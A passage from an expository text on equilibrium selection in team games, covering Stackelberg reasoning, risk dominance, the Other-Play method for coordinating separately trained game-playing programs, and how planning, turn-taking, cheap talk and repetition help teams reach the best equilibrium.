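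### Acting as if the partner could foresee the choice

Andrew Colman and Bacharach proposed another mode of reasoning, Stackelberg reasoning, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which one firm moves first and others respond. A Stackelberg reasoner chooses as if the partner will foresee the choice and give the best reply. In Hi-Lo, the partner would answer High with High, for a payoff of 2, and Low with Low, for a payoff of 1, so the reasoner chooses High.

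Unlike level-*k* reasoning, Stackelberg reasoning leads to the best joint action in every two-player team game that has only one. If player 1 chooses their part of that joint action, player 2's best reply is the other part, and no other choice by player 1 can lead to as high a payoff. Player 2 reasons the same way, so in the climbing game both choose a. Stackelberg reasoners and team reasoners therefore make the same choices in these games, but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma. There, the partner's best reply to either action is to defect, so a Stackelberg reasoner defects too.

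Regan had already examined a very similar argument. Whiff reasons, "If I push, the right thing for Poof will be to push, so Poof will push." The step from what would be right for Poof to what Poof would do is unjustified. Whiff may assume that Poof in fact does the right thing, but if Whiff does not push, the right thing for Poof is not to push. Whiff needs to assume that Poof would do the right thing whatever Whiff did, and nothing in the case supports that, since they cannot influence each other. If both could assume it, each player's choice would determine the other's, which Regan finds paradoxical.

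Gold and Colman answer that Stackelberg reasoners need not believe any of this. They only act as though it were true, to clarify the problem, and their expectations turn out to be correct. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used the same device for games of pure conflict. Social projection differs in that players do take their own choice as evidence of what similar people will choose. Most decision theorists reject projection as a basis for rational choice because it treats correlation as causation.

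The reply removes the false belief, but it also removes the reason for choosing High. In games of pure conflict, the device finds a strategy that guarantees a minimum payoff whatever the opponent does. Choosing High gives no such guarantee, since the payoff is 0 if the partner chooses Low. Two Stackelberg reasoners do have correct expectations, but so do two players who both choose Low because each expects the other to.

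### When there are two best equilibria

All these proposals work only if the payoffs single out one joint action. In the penalty game with $k$ below 10, (a, a) and (c, c) both give each player 10, and the players get $k$ if one chooses a and the other c, so there is no payoff-dominant equilibrium. The fourth premise of Gold and Sugden's argument is therefore false in this game, and a Stackelberg reasoner finds a and c equally good.

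Gold and Colman concede that team reasoning is not well developed for such cases, and suggest that a team might choose a mixed strategy. Suppose nothing outside the payoffs, such as the order of the letters, helps the players tell a from c. If each player tosses a coin to choose between a and c, their expected payoff is $5 + k/2$, which is 5 when $k = 0$ and −45 when $k = -100$. Choosing b together pays 2, so when $k$ is below −6, a team that cannot tell its two best equilibria apart does best by playing the dominated equilibrium, in which both choose b.

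## When a worse equilibrium is the reasonable choice

In the penalty game, a team can do best at a dominated equilibrium because the players cannot tell from the payoffs which of the two best equilibria to choose. Doubt about what a teammate will do can have the same effect, even when there is only one best joint action and every player knows which it is. Harsanyi and Selten devised risk dominance, a test for comparing two equilibria under this kind of doubt.

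### Risk dominance

An equilibrium is strict if any player who deviates alone gets a lower payoff. In a game with two players, two actions each and two strict equilibria, one equilibrium risk-dominates the other if the product of the two players' losses from deviating alone is larger there. In Aumann's Stag Hunt, a hunter who leaves the stag equilibrium alone gets 8 instead of 9, so each hunter's loss is 1 and the product is 1. A hunter who leaves the hare equilibrium alone gets 0 instead of 7, so the product is 49. The hare equilibrium is therefore risk-dominant, although the stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant.

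When the two players are in the same position, as the hunters are, the test is simpler. The risk-dominant action is the one with the higher average payoff against a partner who is equally likely to choose either action. Here hunting stag gives 4.5 on average and hunting hare gives 7.5. Hunting stag is the better choice only if a hunter is more than 7/8 sure that the partner will hunt stag too. Garrido-Merchán has a milder version, in which two stag hunters get 4 each, a hare hunter always gets 3 and a lone stag hunter gets 1. The products are then 1 and 4, and a hunter needs to be more than 2/3 sure.

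A 1993 theorem by Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme gives a reason to expect the risk-dominant equilibrium. It concerns two-by-two games in which each player observes the payoffs with a small private error. According to *Playing it Safe* (2023), as the error shrinks towards zero, players who keep ruling out dominated actions are left with only the risk-dominant equilibrium. Slight uncertainty about the payoffs makes each player uncertain about what their partner will do, and in the Stag Hunt that is enough to rule out hunting the stag.

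### Two players with two actions

The Stag Hunt is not a team game, because a lone stag hunter gets nothing while the partner gets 8. A mismatch therefore hurts only the player who took the risk. In a team game, a mismatch lowers both players' payoffs by the same amount, so the two criteria do not conflict.

*Proposition 6. In a team game with two players and two actions each, the better of two equilibria is also the risk-dominant one.*

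Let the equilibria pay $A$ and $B$, with $A > B$, and let the two mismatches pay $C$ and $D$. A player who leaves the better equilibrium alone ends up at one of the mismatches, so the two players' losses there are $A-C$ and $A-D$. At the worse equilibrium they are $B-C$ and $B-D$. These last two numbers are not negative, because $B$ is an equilibrium, and each is smaller than its counterpart because $A > B$. Therefore

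$$(A-C)(A-D) > (B-C)(B-D).$$

The theory of potential games leads to the same conclusion. *Long-run behavior of games with many players* notes that in two-player games with two strategies, an equilibrium is risk-dominant exactly when it has the larger potential. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2020) writes the potential of such a game as a table with the losses from deviating on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For Aumann's Stag Hunt, the diagonal entries are 1 for the stag and 7 for the hare, although the stag equilibrium has the higher payoff. In a team game the common payoff is itself a potential, so ranking equilibria by potential gives the same order as ranking them by payoff.

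In Garrido-Merchán's example with payoffs 0, $K$ and $-P$, risk dominance and payoff dominance agree, although he writes that they conflict. A player who leaves the equilibrium worth $K$ loses $K+P$, while one who leaves the equilibrium worth 0 loses only $P$. Since $(K+P)^2 > P^2$, the better equilibrium is risk-dominant however large the penalty is. A large penalty only makes the two equilibria nearly tied in risk dominance. A player should aim for $K$ if the partner does so with probability above $P/(K+2P)$, which is 49.75 per cent when $K=1$ and $P=100$. This threshold rises towards one half as $P$ grows but never reaches it.

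That game treats the two players alike. When the two mismatches have different payoffs, one player may need much more confidence in their partner than the other does, but Proposition 6 implies, after some algebra, that the two probability thresholds add up to less than 1. In Regan's variant of Whiff and Poof, the world is worth 5 if only Whiff pushes and 0 if only Poof does. Whiff should push if Poof pushes with probability above 1/11, and Poof should push if Whiff pushes with probability above 6/11. The thresholds sum to 7/11, so pushing is risk-dominant, even though Poof should not push if Whiff pushes with probability 1/2.

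The same holds if the players are unreliable. Suppose the team aims for one equilibrium and each player independently slips and plays the other action with probability $\varepsilon$. The chance of a mismatch is the same whichever equilibrium they aim for, so aiming for the better one gives an average payoff $(A-B)(1-2\varepsilon)$ higher than aiming for the worse one. This difference is positive whenever the players do what they intend more than half the time.

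Risk aversion does not change this either, provided both players have the same attitude to risk. Replacing each payoff with its utility keeps the payoffs in the same order, so the result is another team game and Proposition 6 applies to it. Stag hunts are more sensitive to risk attitudes. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) models a population whose members learn by noisy best replies. If one equilibrium has the higher payoff and the other has the better worst case, the population's attitude to risk can determine which one it settles on. If a single equilibrium has both advantages, the population settles on it whatever its attitude to risk.

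### A third action

Proposition 6 extends to any pair of equilibria in a larger two-player team game if the players use only the actions in those equilibria. In the climbing game restricted to a and b, (a, a) gives 11, (b, b) gives 7, and a mismatch gives −30. The products of the two players' losses from deviating alone are 41² = 1,681 at (a, a) and 37² = 1,369 at (b, b), so (a, a) is risk-dominant. A player should choose a if the partner does so with probability above 37/78, about 47 per cent.

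Adding c makes a much harder to justify. These are the average payoffs against a partner who picks each of the three actions with equal probability:

| Action | Player 1's average | Player 2's average |
|---|---|---|
| a | −6.33 | −6.33 |
| b | −5.67 | −7.67 |
| c | 1.67 | 3.67 |

Matignon and colleagues give the figures for player 1, for whom the action that belongs to the best equilibrium is the worst of the three. (Player 2's figures differ because the game is not symmetric: (b, c) pays 6 and (c, b) pays 0.)

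A partner who picks at random is an extreme case, so suppose instead that player 1 is sure player 2 will choose a or b, and believes that the probability of a is $p$. Player 1's expected payoff is then $41p - 30$ from a, $7 - 37p$ from b, and 0 from c. Action a is best only if $p$ is at least 30/41, about 73 per cent. Action b is best below 7/37, about 19 per cent, and c is best in between. Player 2 must be even more confident that player 1 will choose a before choosing a too, at least 36/47 or about 77 per cent, because player 2 gets 6 from c when player 1 chooses b, while player 1 gets 0 from c when player 2 chooses b.

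The third action, c, belongs to neither equilibrium, yet it raises player 1's threshold from 47 to 73 per cent. Without c, a player who doubted the partner could only swap one risk of losing 30 for another, but c avoids both risks. If the penalty were $M$ instead of 30, the threshold would be $M/(M+11)$, which approaches 1 as $M$ grows. The threshold also depends on which other action the partner might choose. If the partner chooses either a or c, player 1 should choose a when the partner's probability of choosing a is above 5/16.

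Matignon and colleagues call an equilibrium shadowed if one player's deviation from it can lead to a lower payoff than any single deviation from some other joint action. In the climbing game, a single deviation from (a, a) or (b, b) can lead to −30, while a single deviation from (c, c) never leads to less than 0. So (c, c) shadows both equilibria, although it is not an equilibrium itself.

If (b, c) gives 4 instead of 6, the safe joint action (c, c) becomes an equilibrium too, because neither player gains by leaving it. The game then has pure equilibria worth 11, 7 and 5. Suppose the players agree on a plan, but each of them slips with probability $\varepsilon$ and then picks one of the other two actions at random. Aiming for (a, a) is best as long as $\varepsilon$ is below 6/35, about 17 per cent. Above that, and up to 2/3, where each player is choosing uniformly among all three actions,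 the team does best by aiming for (c, c), its worst pure equilibrium. This argument does not require either player to be pessimistic about the other, since both know the plan and try to follow it.

### A third player

With three players, two actions each are enough to bring risk back. Three colleagues each decide whether to switch to a new procedure. One person who switches alone causes a little trouble, but two who switch without the third cause chaos:

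| Number who switch | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common payoff | **5** | 4 | −20 | **10** |

Both marked outcomes are strict equilibria. If each of the other two players tosses a coin, the average payoff is −6.5 for switching and −1.75 for keeping the old procedure. If each of the others switches independently with probability $p$, switching is the better choice only when $p$ is above about 62 per cent. With only two players in the same position and two actions each, the threshold could never be that high. If each member fails to follow the plan more than about 7 per cent but less than half of the time, the team does better by planning to keep the old procedure.

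The losses from deviating instead favor the better equilibrium. A player who leaves it lowers the team's payoff by 30, while one who leaves the worse equilibrium lowers it by 1. For two players with two actions, the size of the losses, the potential and, in symmetric games, the best reply to a partner who chooses at random all select the same equilibrium. *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games* reports Kim's finding that this agreement breaks down with more than two players. The example shows that it can break down even when all players receive the same payoff, since the best equilibrium still has the highest potential but is no longer the best reply to partners who choose at random.

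The threshold can rise further as the team grows. Suppose the outcome is disastrous only when all but one of $n$ players switch. A player who switches meets disaster if exactly one of the others does not, which has probability $(n-1)p^{n-2}(1-p)$. A player who does not switch meets disaster if all the others do, which has probability $p^{n-1}$. If the disaster is bad enough to outweigh everything else, switching is better only when $p$ is above $(n-1)/n$, which is one half for two players, two thirds for three and 90 per cent for ten.

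### Two best equilibria that clash

Players in all of these games know which joint action is best and doubt only whether the others will do their part. In the penalty game with $k$ below 10, even two perfectly reliable players can fail to coordinate, because they get only $k$ if they aim for different best equilibria. Matignon and colleagues call this the Pareto-selection problem, which arises whenever a game has at least two incompatible Pareto-optimal equilibria.

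If nothing distinguishes a from c, tossing a coin between them beats choosing b together until $k$ falls to −6, where the comparison switches. The players could also mix all three actions. Let $x$ be the probability that a player chooses a or c, with the two equally likely. If both players use the same $x$, the expected payoff is

$$\frac{10+k}{2}\,x^2 + 2(1-x)^2.$$

When $k$ is above −14, this curve bends upwards, so its highest point is at $x=0$ or $x=1$. When $k$ is −14 or lower, the curve falls all the way from $x=0$ to $x=1$. In both cases, a partial mixture with b is never best.

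The coin tosses are an equilibrium when $k$ is at least −10, because against a partner who tosses a coin, a and c are equally good and at least as good as b, which is worth 0. So on either side of the switch, the best that such players can do is an equilibrium that (a, a) and (c, c) both dominate.

Harsanyi and Selten built this kind of restriction into their theory. They required a solution to depend only on the structure of the game, so that renaming the players or the actions cannot change it. Swapping the names a and c for both players leaves the penalty game unchanged but turns (a, a) into (c, c), so neither can be the solution. When $k=0$, three equilibria respect this symmetry: both players tossing a coin between a and c, worth 5; (b, b), worth 2; and a mixture of all three actions, worth about 1.4.

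Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, use a related assumption for a more modest purpose. They assume that people play two games with the same structure in corresponding ways, and work out when someone choosing a game for others to play can be sure that one will turn out better than another. They avoid predicting which equilibrium people will reach because they consider equilibrium selection "an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem".

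The case for (b, b) weakens if the players have anything in common besides the payoffs. If both know the order of the alphabet and expect each other to use it, they can choose a and get 10. The case also weakens if they play repeatedly. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that Craig Boutilier proposed in 1999, in which players pick at random among the optimal actions until they match, and then keep playing those actions. In the penalty game, each random attempt matches half the time, so on average they fail about once, which gives them $10-k$ less than a match would. With $k=-100$, that loss is 110, and each round at 10 instead of 2 makes up 8 of it. A team that will play 14 rounds or more should therefore try for one of the best equilibria, and a team with fewer rounds should play b throughout.

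### Other-Play

The difficulty became practical when researchers began to pair game-playing programs that they had trained separately. In self-play, a program trains with a copy of itself, and the two can settle on any convention that works. A program from another training run may have settled on a different one. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with two strangers who each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 and the tenth is worth 0.9. If the levers have no labels, strangers who both choose a lever worth 1 match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. If they both choose the 0.9 lever, they score 0.9 every time. Both pulling the 0.9 lever is a strict equilibrium, even though the nine equilibria in which both pull the same lever worth 1 dominate it.

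Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, makes this choice automatically. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\; J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)),$$

where $J$ is the expected payoff, $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' policies, and $\phi$ is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, picked at random. In other words, a program learns to do well with a partner who has the same policy but may have broken the ties differently. In the penalty game, "always choose a" scores 10 when $\phi$ keeps the names and $k$ when it swaps them, an average of $(10+k)/2$. "Always choose b" scores 2. Other-Play therefore switches to the dominated equilibrium at $k=-6$, as the players who could not tell a from c did.

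In 30 training runs on the lever game, programs trained by self-play scored 1 with their own training partner and failed with partners from other runs. Programs trained with Other-Play scored 0.9 with both. Hu and colleagues then turned to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and give each other hints. The highest score is 25. Renaming the five colours leaves the game unchanged, so Other-Play trained each program with a partner whose colours it had shuffled. The researchers trained 12 programs with each method and paired them in every combination:

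| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with a separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Respecting the symmetry barely lowered scores here, unlike in the lever game. Hanabi evidently has strategies that score nearly as well without any convention about particular colours. The extra task of learning to predict whether a card is playable helped for a different reason. It encouraged programs to act on what they knew about the cards instead of on private signals.

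Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with their best Other-Play program and one with a leading self-play program. People averaged 15.75 points with Other-Play and 9.15 with self-play. Across the 20 decks, scores were higher with Other-Play on 15, lower on three and tied on two. This is good evidence that conventions from self-play confuse human partners, but weaker evidence that people choose as Other-Play would, since people can find a program easier to understand even if it doesn't reason as they do.

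Pulling the 0.9 lever makes sense only if the partner is likely enough to do the same. Treutlein and colleagues point out that a program trained to do well with partners from self-play would pick at random among the levers worth 1, because none of those partners ever pulls the 0.9 lever. Suppose a share $f$ of partners pull the 0.9 lever and the rest pick at random among the other nine. The 0.9 lever then earns $0.9f$ on average and any other lever earns $(1-f)/9$, so the 0.9 lever is better when $f$ is above about 11 per cent.

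Hu and colleagues also argued that Other-Play is the best rule the designers of two programs could agree on if they cannot rely on shared labels. Treutlein and colleagues proved that this is not true in general, because several incompatible policies can tie for the highest Other-Play score. The penalty game shows this if the payoff for (a, b) is 1 instead of 0. No relabelling then turns a into c, so "always choose a" and "always choose c" both get an Other-Play score of 10, and separate training runs may pick different ones. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this flaw, rather than a failure of training, may explain why the Other-Play programs in the table's second row scored more than 8 points lower with strangers than with their training partners.

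To fix this, they add a tie-breaking rule that all the players share. They prove that Other-Play with such a rule is optimal for a formal version of the problem without labels, and that it is an equilibrium for every player to use it. But they doubt that this solves the original problem. A shared tie-breaking rule is an arbitrary convention, which is what the researchers had set out to avoid, and strangers who could agree on one could presumably agree on which lever to pull. Treutlein and colleagues therefore propose a different formulation, in which designers may share high-level ideas for a learning method but not code, parameters or random seeds. They leave it informal because it is hard to separate an idea from an implementation detail.

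### What it costs to use the same strategy

Players, like actions, can be interchangeable. If every member of a team runs the same program, they all use the same strategy, and the best one available may be a dominated equilibrium. Emmons and colleagues proved that a locally best shared strategy is an equilibrium, but their theorem doesn't guarantee a high payoff. In their example, two identical taxis average 1.5 by tossing coins, though they would get 2 by splitting up.

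The taxis could improve on their coin tosses by shifting their probabilities slightly in opposite directions. When they go to work with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the expected payoff is $1 + p + q - 2pq$. At $p = q = 0.5$, changing only one probability leaves the payoff at 1.5, but raising $p$ by $\delta$ while lowering $q$ by $\delta$ gives $1.5 + 2\delta^2$. Emmons and colleagues prove that, except in degenerate games, where players are indifferent in particular ways, small joint changes can improve on a locally best shared strategy if it is mixed but not if it is pure.

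They generated 100 games of each size, with two to five players and two to five actions each, and searched for the best strategy that all the players could share. In games with random payoffs, the best one they found was mixed in 36 to 60 per cent of games, depending on the size. It was never mixed in games that always pay most when everybody chooses the same action. Using the same strategy therefore reduces the payoff most when a task rewards players for doing different things.

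The loss in payoff depends on the task. Suppose $n$ identical taxis choose among $n$ groups with different destinations, and the payoff is the number of groups served. The best shared strategy is to pick a group at random, which serves $n\left(1-(1-1/n)^n\right)$ groups on average. That is 75 per cent of them for two taxis, about 65 per cent for ten, and never less than 63 per cent. If the team scores only when every group gets a taxi, this strategy succeeds half the time with two taxis and about once in 2,750 attempts with ten. Taxis that differ in some way can avoid the problem. In a version of the game where one taxi has a permit only for the work entrance and the other only for the home entrance, the best joint action is for each to go where it can get in.

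Whether a team of identical players should settle for the safe equilibrium depends on how much larger the alternative reward is. The ten robots get 1 if all choose a, and a higher amount $R$ if one chooses b and the other nine choose c. Their best shared strategy for getting $R$ is for each to choose b with probability 1/10 and c otherwise, which succeeds about 39 per cent of the time. So choosing a is the best shared strategy as long as $R$ is below about 2.6. If $R$ is 100, randomising between b and c is worth almost 39, far more than the 1 they get from choosing a. But no small change to the shared strategy improves on all choosing a, so a method that improves the robots' common program in small steps would leave them choosing a.

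## Procedures that lead a team to the best equilibrium

Players who choose once, simultaneously and without talking may have good reason to settle for a poor equilibrium. If a single planner chooses for everyone, or if the players take turns, talk first or play many times, we can sometimes prove that the team reaches the best equilibrium. The assumptions behind these proofs vary widely, and some fail easily.

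### One planner for the whole team

A single person or program that chooses for the whole team finds the highest entry in the payoff table, picking any one if several tie, and tells each player their part. The players can do without this planner if they all run the same search, but they must agree on an order so that they all take the first of the tied entries. Garrido-Merchán warns that treating a team game as one planner's decision problem gives the correct best payoff but does not show which of several best joint actions each player will aim for when they choose separately.

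The search is quick only if the payoff table is already written out. In the network game, where each point picks a side and the payoff is the total weight of the links between the sides, 100 points have at most 4,950 links but about $10^{30}$ joint actions. Finding the best division is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every network.

Private information has a similar effect. Chu and Halpern (2001), in *On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games*, study team games in which chance picks a state of the world, each player observes something about it, and each then acts once. If there are 100 states and two players, each with ten possible observations and ten actions, the game has 10,000 payoffs. But a strategy assigns an action to every observation, so each player has $10^{10}$ strategies and the table of joint strategies has $10^{20}$ cells.

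Their proof that finding the best joint strategy is hard turns a logic puzzle into a game. The puzzle asks whether some choice of truth values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause is a statement such as "$x$ is true, or $y$ is false, or $z$ is true". Chance picks a clause and one of its three options. Player 1 learns only the variable in that option and declares it true or false. Player 2 learns only the clause and names one of its options. The team gets 3 if player 2 names the option that chance picked and player 1's declaration makes it true, and 0 otherwise. Player 2 names the option that chance picked one time in three, so the average payoff is the share of clauses in which player 2 names an option that player 1's declarations make true. This average can reach 1 only if the puzzle has a solution, so a method that always finds the best joint strategy could solve every such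 puzzle, and these puzzles are NP-complete. Chu and Halpern add that getting within a fixed fraction of the optimum is just as hard.

It is easy to find an equilibrium of this game, but hard to find the best one. Each improving change increases the number of satisfied clauses by at least one, so with $n$ clauses the players reach an equilibrium after at most $n$ improvements.

The problem becomes easy again if chance plays no part or if everyone sees the whole state. But it stays NP-complete even if no player ever considers more than three states possible. Chu and Halpern left the two-state case open, and Woeginger (2003) showed that it is easy. In that case, the states link the two players' observations into chains and loops, and a planner can work along each in turn.

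Finding the best equilibrium becomes much harder when players act over many steps. A player with two actions and two possible observations per step has about 2 billion policies for a five-step problem and about $9 \times 10^{18}$ for a six-step one. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that planning for two or more such players is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Its hardest problems provably have no polynomial-time solution method, whereas for NP-complete problems this is only widely believed. Garrido-Merchán explains that a planner can convert such a problem exactly into one for a single decision-maker, but only with a full model of how the situation changes and what each player will observe.

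### Taking turns in full view

*Proposition 7. Let the players of a finite team game choose one after another, each seeing all the earlier choices. If every player makes the best available choice whatever has happened before, the team gets the highest payoff.*

The proof works backwards from the last player, who sees everyone else's action and picks the one that gives the team the most. The player before that knows this, and so picks the action that leads to the highest payoff after the last player's reply. Repeating the step back to the first player gives

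$$\max_{a_1}\,\max_{a_2} \cdots \max_{a_n}\; u(a_1, \dots, a_n),$$

which is the highest entry in the table. Ties make no difference, because two actions that are equally good for the player choosing are equally good for everyone.

If player 1 moves first in the climbing game, player 2's best replies to a, b and c are a, b and c, with payoffs of 11, 7 and 5, so player 1 chooses a. If player 2 moves first, player 1's best replies are a, b and b, with payoffs of 11, 7 and 6, so player 2 also chooses a. In both cases the second player sees the first player's choice, which a Stackelberg reasoner only pretends will happen.

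The words "whatever has happened before" are essential. Suppose player 2 plans to play b whatever player 1 does. Player 1's best reply is b, so the team gets 7. Neither player can gain by changing plans alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium of the game with turns. But it depends on player 2's intention to answer a with b and lose 30, which player 2 has no reason to do once player 1 has chosen a. An equilibrium is called subgame-perfect if everyone's strategy is a best reply after every possible history, which rules out such plans.

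Taking turns also depends on player 2 reliably seeing player 1's move. If there is a chance $\varepsilon$ that player 2 misses the move and plays b, player 1 expects $11 - 41\varepsilon$ from a and 7 from b, so a is worth choosing only if $\varepsilon$ is below 4/41, or about 10 per cent. Lagunoff and Matsui (1996), in *Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games*, mention a result by Stephen Morris that coordination of this kind also breaks down when the timing of moves is not common knowledge.

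When players have private information, the first mover cannot use what the later players know, but the later players can learn from the first move. If one of the two rescuers enters the door indicated by their own signal and the other sees this and follows, both choose the right door 80 per cent of the time and their average payoff is 6. They would get the same average by comparing signals, whatever the penalty for splitting up.

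### Talking before choosing

Most teams can talk, even when joining a planner or waiting for a turn is impractical. Economists call talk "cheap" when it is free, binds nobody and cannot be checked. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives two tests for whether a listener should believe a statement of intent. The statement is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it, and self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

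In the climbing game, "I will play a" passes both tests when player 1 says it. If player 2 believes it, player 2 will play a, and player 1 then does best to play a too. If player 1 secretly planned to play b, it would not want to be believed, because player 2 would play a and the team would get −30. "I will play c" fails self-commitment when player 2 says it. If player 1 believes it, player 1's best reply is b, and player 2 would then rather play b as well.

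Talk about an action already taken is simpler still. A teammate who has acted wants the partner to know what they did, because the partner's best reply to the truth also gives the speaker the best result still possible. This holds for any action in any two-player team game, but not in the Stag Hunt, for the reason Aumann gave about promises. Schlag and Vida (2020), in *Believing When Credible*, find more generally that the credibility of talk depends on its timing.

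Talk can also select among equally good equilibria, which the payoff-dominance principle cannot do. Farrell and Rabin imagine two colleagues who want to eat together in a town with three good restaurants and a poor one by the railway station. Each gets 3 from meeting at a good restaurant and 1 from meeting at the poor one. If one of them says "I'm off to Eatery 2", the other will go there too. In the penalty game with $k = -100$, the team gets 10 if one player announces "a", whereas players who cannot talk would settle for 2.

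If both players speak at once, they may name different places. Farrell and Rabin compare this to two pedestrians who keep stepping aside in the same direction. Players with shared payoffs can resolve the mismatch if they can keep talking. If each names a or c at random until they match, the chance that they still haven't matched after five rounds is 1 in 32. A mismatch in talk doesn't lower their payoff, unlike a failed attempt in the game itself. Matthew Rabin proved that with enough rounds of talk, in every equilibrium he considers plausible, each player gets at least what they would get in the other player's favourite equilibrium. In a team game, that is the highest payoff.

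Adding cheap talk to a game never removes a poor equilibrium, because the players can always ignore what is said. If player 2 plays b whatever player 1 says, player 1 may as well make random noises and play b too, and if player 1 is making random noises, player 2 is right to ignore them. Every game with cheap talk has a "babbling" equilibrium of this kind. Farrell and Rabin think that babbling is absurd between people who share a language, because listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask whether the speaker has a motive to mislead. If it is common knowledge that players believe messages that pass both tests, the two colleagues eat together somewhere good in every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the restaurant game. This is an assumption about how people listen, as payoff dominance is an assumption about what they expect. It is a weaker assumption, since people only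 have to believe statements that nobody would have a reason to make falsely.

Kim and Sobel (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Pre-Play Communication*, model a finite population that repeatedly plays a two-player game. Before each game, the two players send each other messages that have no built-in meaning. One person at a time may change strategy, and sometimes that person is one of those doing worst. They may switch to any strategy that does at least as well as their current one, but never to a worse one.

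Suppose everyone in such a population says "hello" and plays Low in Hi-Lo. Nobody ever says "ahoy", so how people would react to it doesn't affect their payoffs, and those reactions can drift. At some point, more than half of the possible partners may happen to be ready to answer "ahoy" with High. Someone who then says "ahoy" and plays High averages more than the usual 1, and others copy the habit until everyone gets 2. The population doesn't drift back, because any change away from the best payoff is a loss. Kim and Sobel prove that with at least two messages, the population reaches the best payoff with certainty and stays there, in any game where one pair of payoffs is better for both players than every other.

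Kim and Sobel do not estimate how long this takes but suspect that it could be long, since one side of the population has to drift while the other does not change. The requirement is also harder to meet when mistakes carry a larger penalty. In a population that plays (b, b) in the climbing game, more than 37/41 of partners, about 90 per cent, must already be prepared to answer the new message with a before anyone gains by sending it, and nothing pushes them towards doing so. If players mix their strategies, there may also be no unused message left, and Kim and Sobel cite other models of evolution in which a poor outcome is stable despite the talk. Hurkens and Schlag (1999), in *Communication, Coordination, and Efficiency in Evolutionary One-Population Models*, find that when all players come from one population and need to match actions, talk secures the best outcome only if it involves some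 commitment.

### Playing the same game many times

Playing Hi-Lo every day does not guarantee that a team will eventually settle on High. If each player chooses Low every day whatever has happened before, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so the worse equilibrium survives any number of repetitions.

*Cooperation and Bounded Recall* (Aumann and Sorin, 1989) shows that a little doubt about the partner's rationality can rule out bad pure-strategy equilibria when a game is repeated. Each player thinks the other is almost certainly rational but might be an automaton with bounded recall, whose choice depends only on its partner's last few moves. Every rule of the kind "always play this action" has some chance of being the automaton's rule. If a two-player game has one payoff pair that is best for both players, a long enough repetition of it has pure-strategy equilibria, and all of them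 come close to that payoff.

Suppose both players always choose Low in equilibrium, and player 2 then starts choosing High every day. A rational player 2 would not do this, so player 1 concludes that the partner is an automaton. Player 1 can then safely experiment to learn the automaton's rule, because an automaton with a short memory soon forgets what player 1 tried. The experiments reduce the total payoff by a fixed amount, however long the game lasts. Afterward, player 1 chooses High, and player 2 gets 2 nearly every day. Player 2 would therefore gain by pretending to be an automaton, so always choosing Low is not an equilibrium.

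Forgetting matters because player 1 will not experiment with a partner who might hold a grudge. Aumann and Sorin illustrate this with the following team game:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | **3** | 1 | 0 |
| Middle | 1 | **2** | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | **0** |

Suppose the possible automata include one that plays Top until the partner has played Left once, and then plays Bottom forever. Player 2 sees player 1 playing Top and considers trying Left. If player 1 always plays Top, Left yields 3 a day from then on. If player 1 is using the automaton that switches to Bottom, Left yields 3 once and then nothing. Continuing with Middle yields 1 a day in either case. Player 2 will therefore not try Left if the chance of the switching automaton is above two thirds. Player 1, expecting this, will not try Top, so the team keeps getting 2 a day.

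The theorem also fails with three players or with mixed strategies. Any two of three players can use each other's actions as a record and so hold a grudge against the third. Mixed strategies undo the result even in the game that pays 1 if both players cooperate and 0 otherwise, where any average payoff between 0 and 1 is close to that of some mixed equilibrium. So repetition helps two players who forgive and do not randomise, but not necessarily every team that plays together for a long time.

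### Changing actions one at a time

Lagunoff and Matsui kept the players fully rational and changed the timing. Player 1 can change action only in odd periods and player 2 only in even ones, but the team receives a payoff in every period. A payoff one period later is worth $\delta < 1$ times as much as a payoff now. Total payoffs are scaled so that receiving $x$ in every period is worth $x$.

*Proposition 8. In any subgame-perfect equilibrium of this game, a team that is at a best joint action, with payoff $u^*$, gets $u^*$ from then on.*

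Let $v$ be the lowest value that the equilibrium ever gives a team that is currently at the best joint action (strictly, the greatest lower bound). The player whose turn it is can leave everything as it is. The team then collects $u^*$ now and is still at the best joint action next period, when its prospects are worth at least $v$. Therefore

$$v \ge (1-\delta)\,u^* + \delta v,$$

which simplifies to $v \ge u^*$. The step relies on the common payoff, because $v$ has to be a lower bound whichever player moves next. If the payoffs were separate, the partner might punish the first player for staying put. In a team game, anyone who punishes a teammate suffers just as much.

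Patient players also reach the best joint action from any other joint action. If a partner is already doing their part, the other player joins in at the first chance, since the team then earns $u^*$ forever. Knowing this, a player will do their own part first if they value the future enough to accept one bad period. In the climbing game, a player at (b, b) could switch to a, which lowers the team's payoff by 37 in the first period and raises it by 4 in every later one. The switch is worthwhile if $\delta$ is above 37/41.

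Action c makes the best equilibrium harder to reach when the players choose at once, but it lets them reach it with smaller losses when they move in turn. Player 2 first switches from b to c, which gives the team 6. Player 1 then switches to a, which gives 0, and player 2 switches to a, which gives 11 from then on. The team gives up 1 and then 7 instead of 37, and this route is worthwhile if $\delta$ is above about 0.68.

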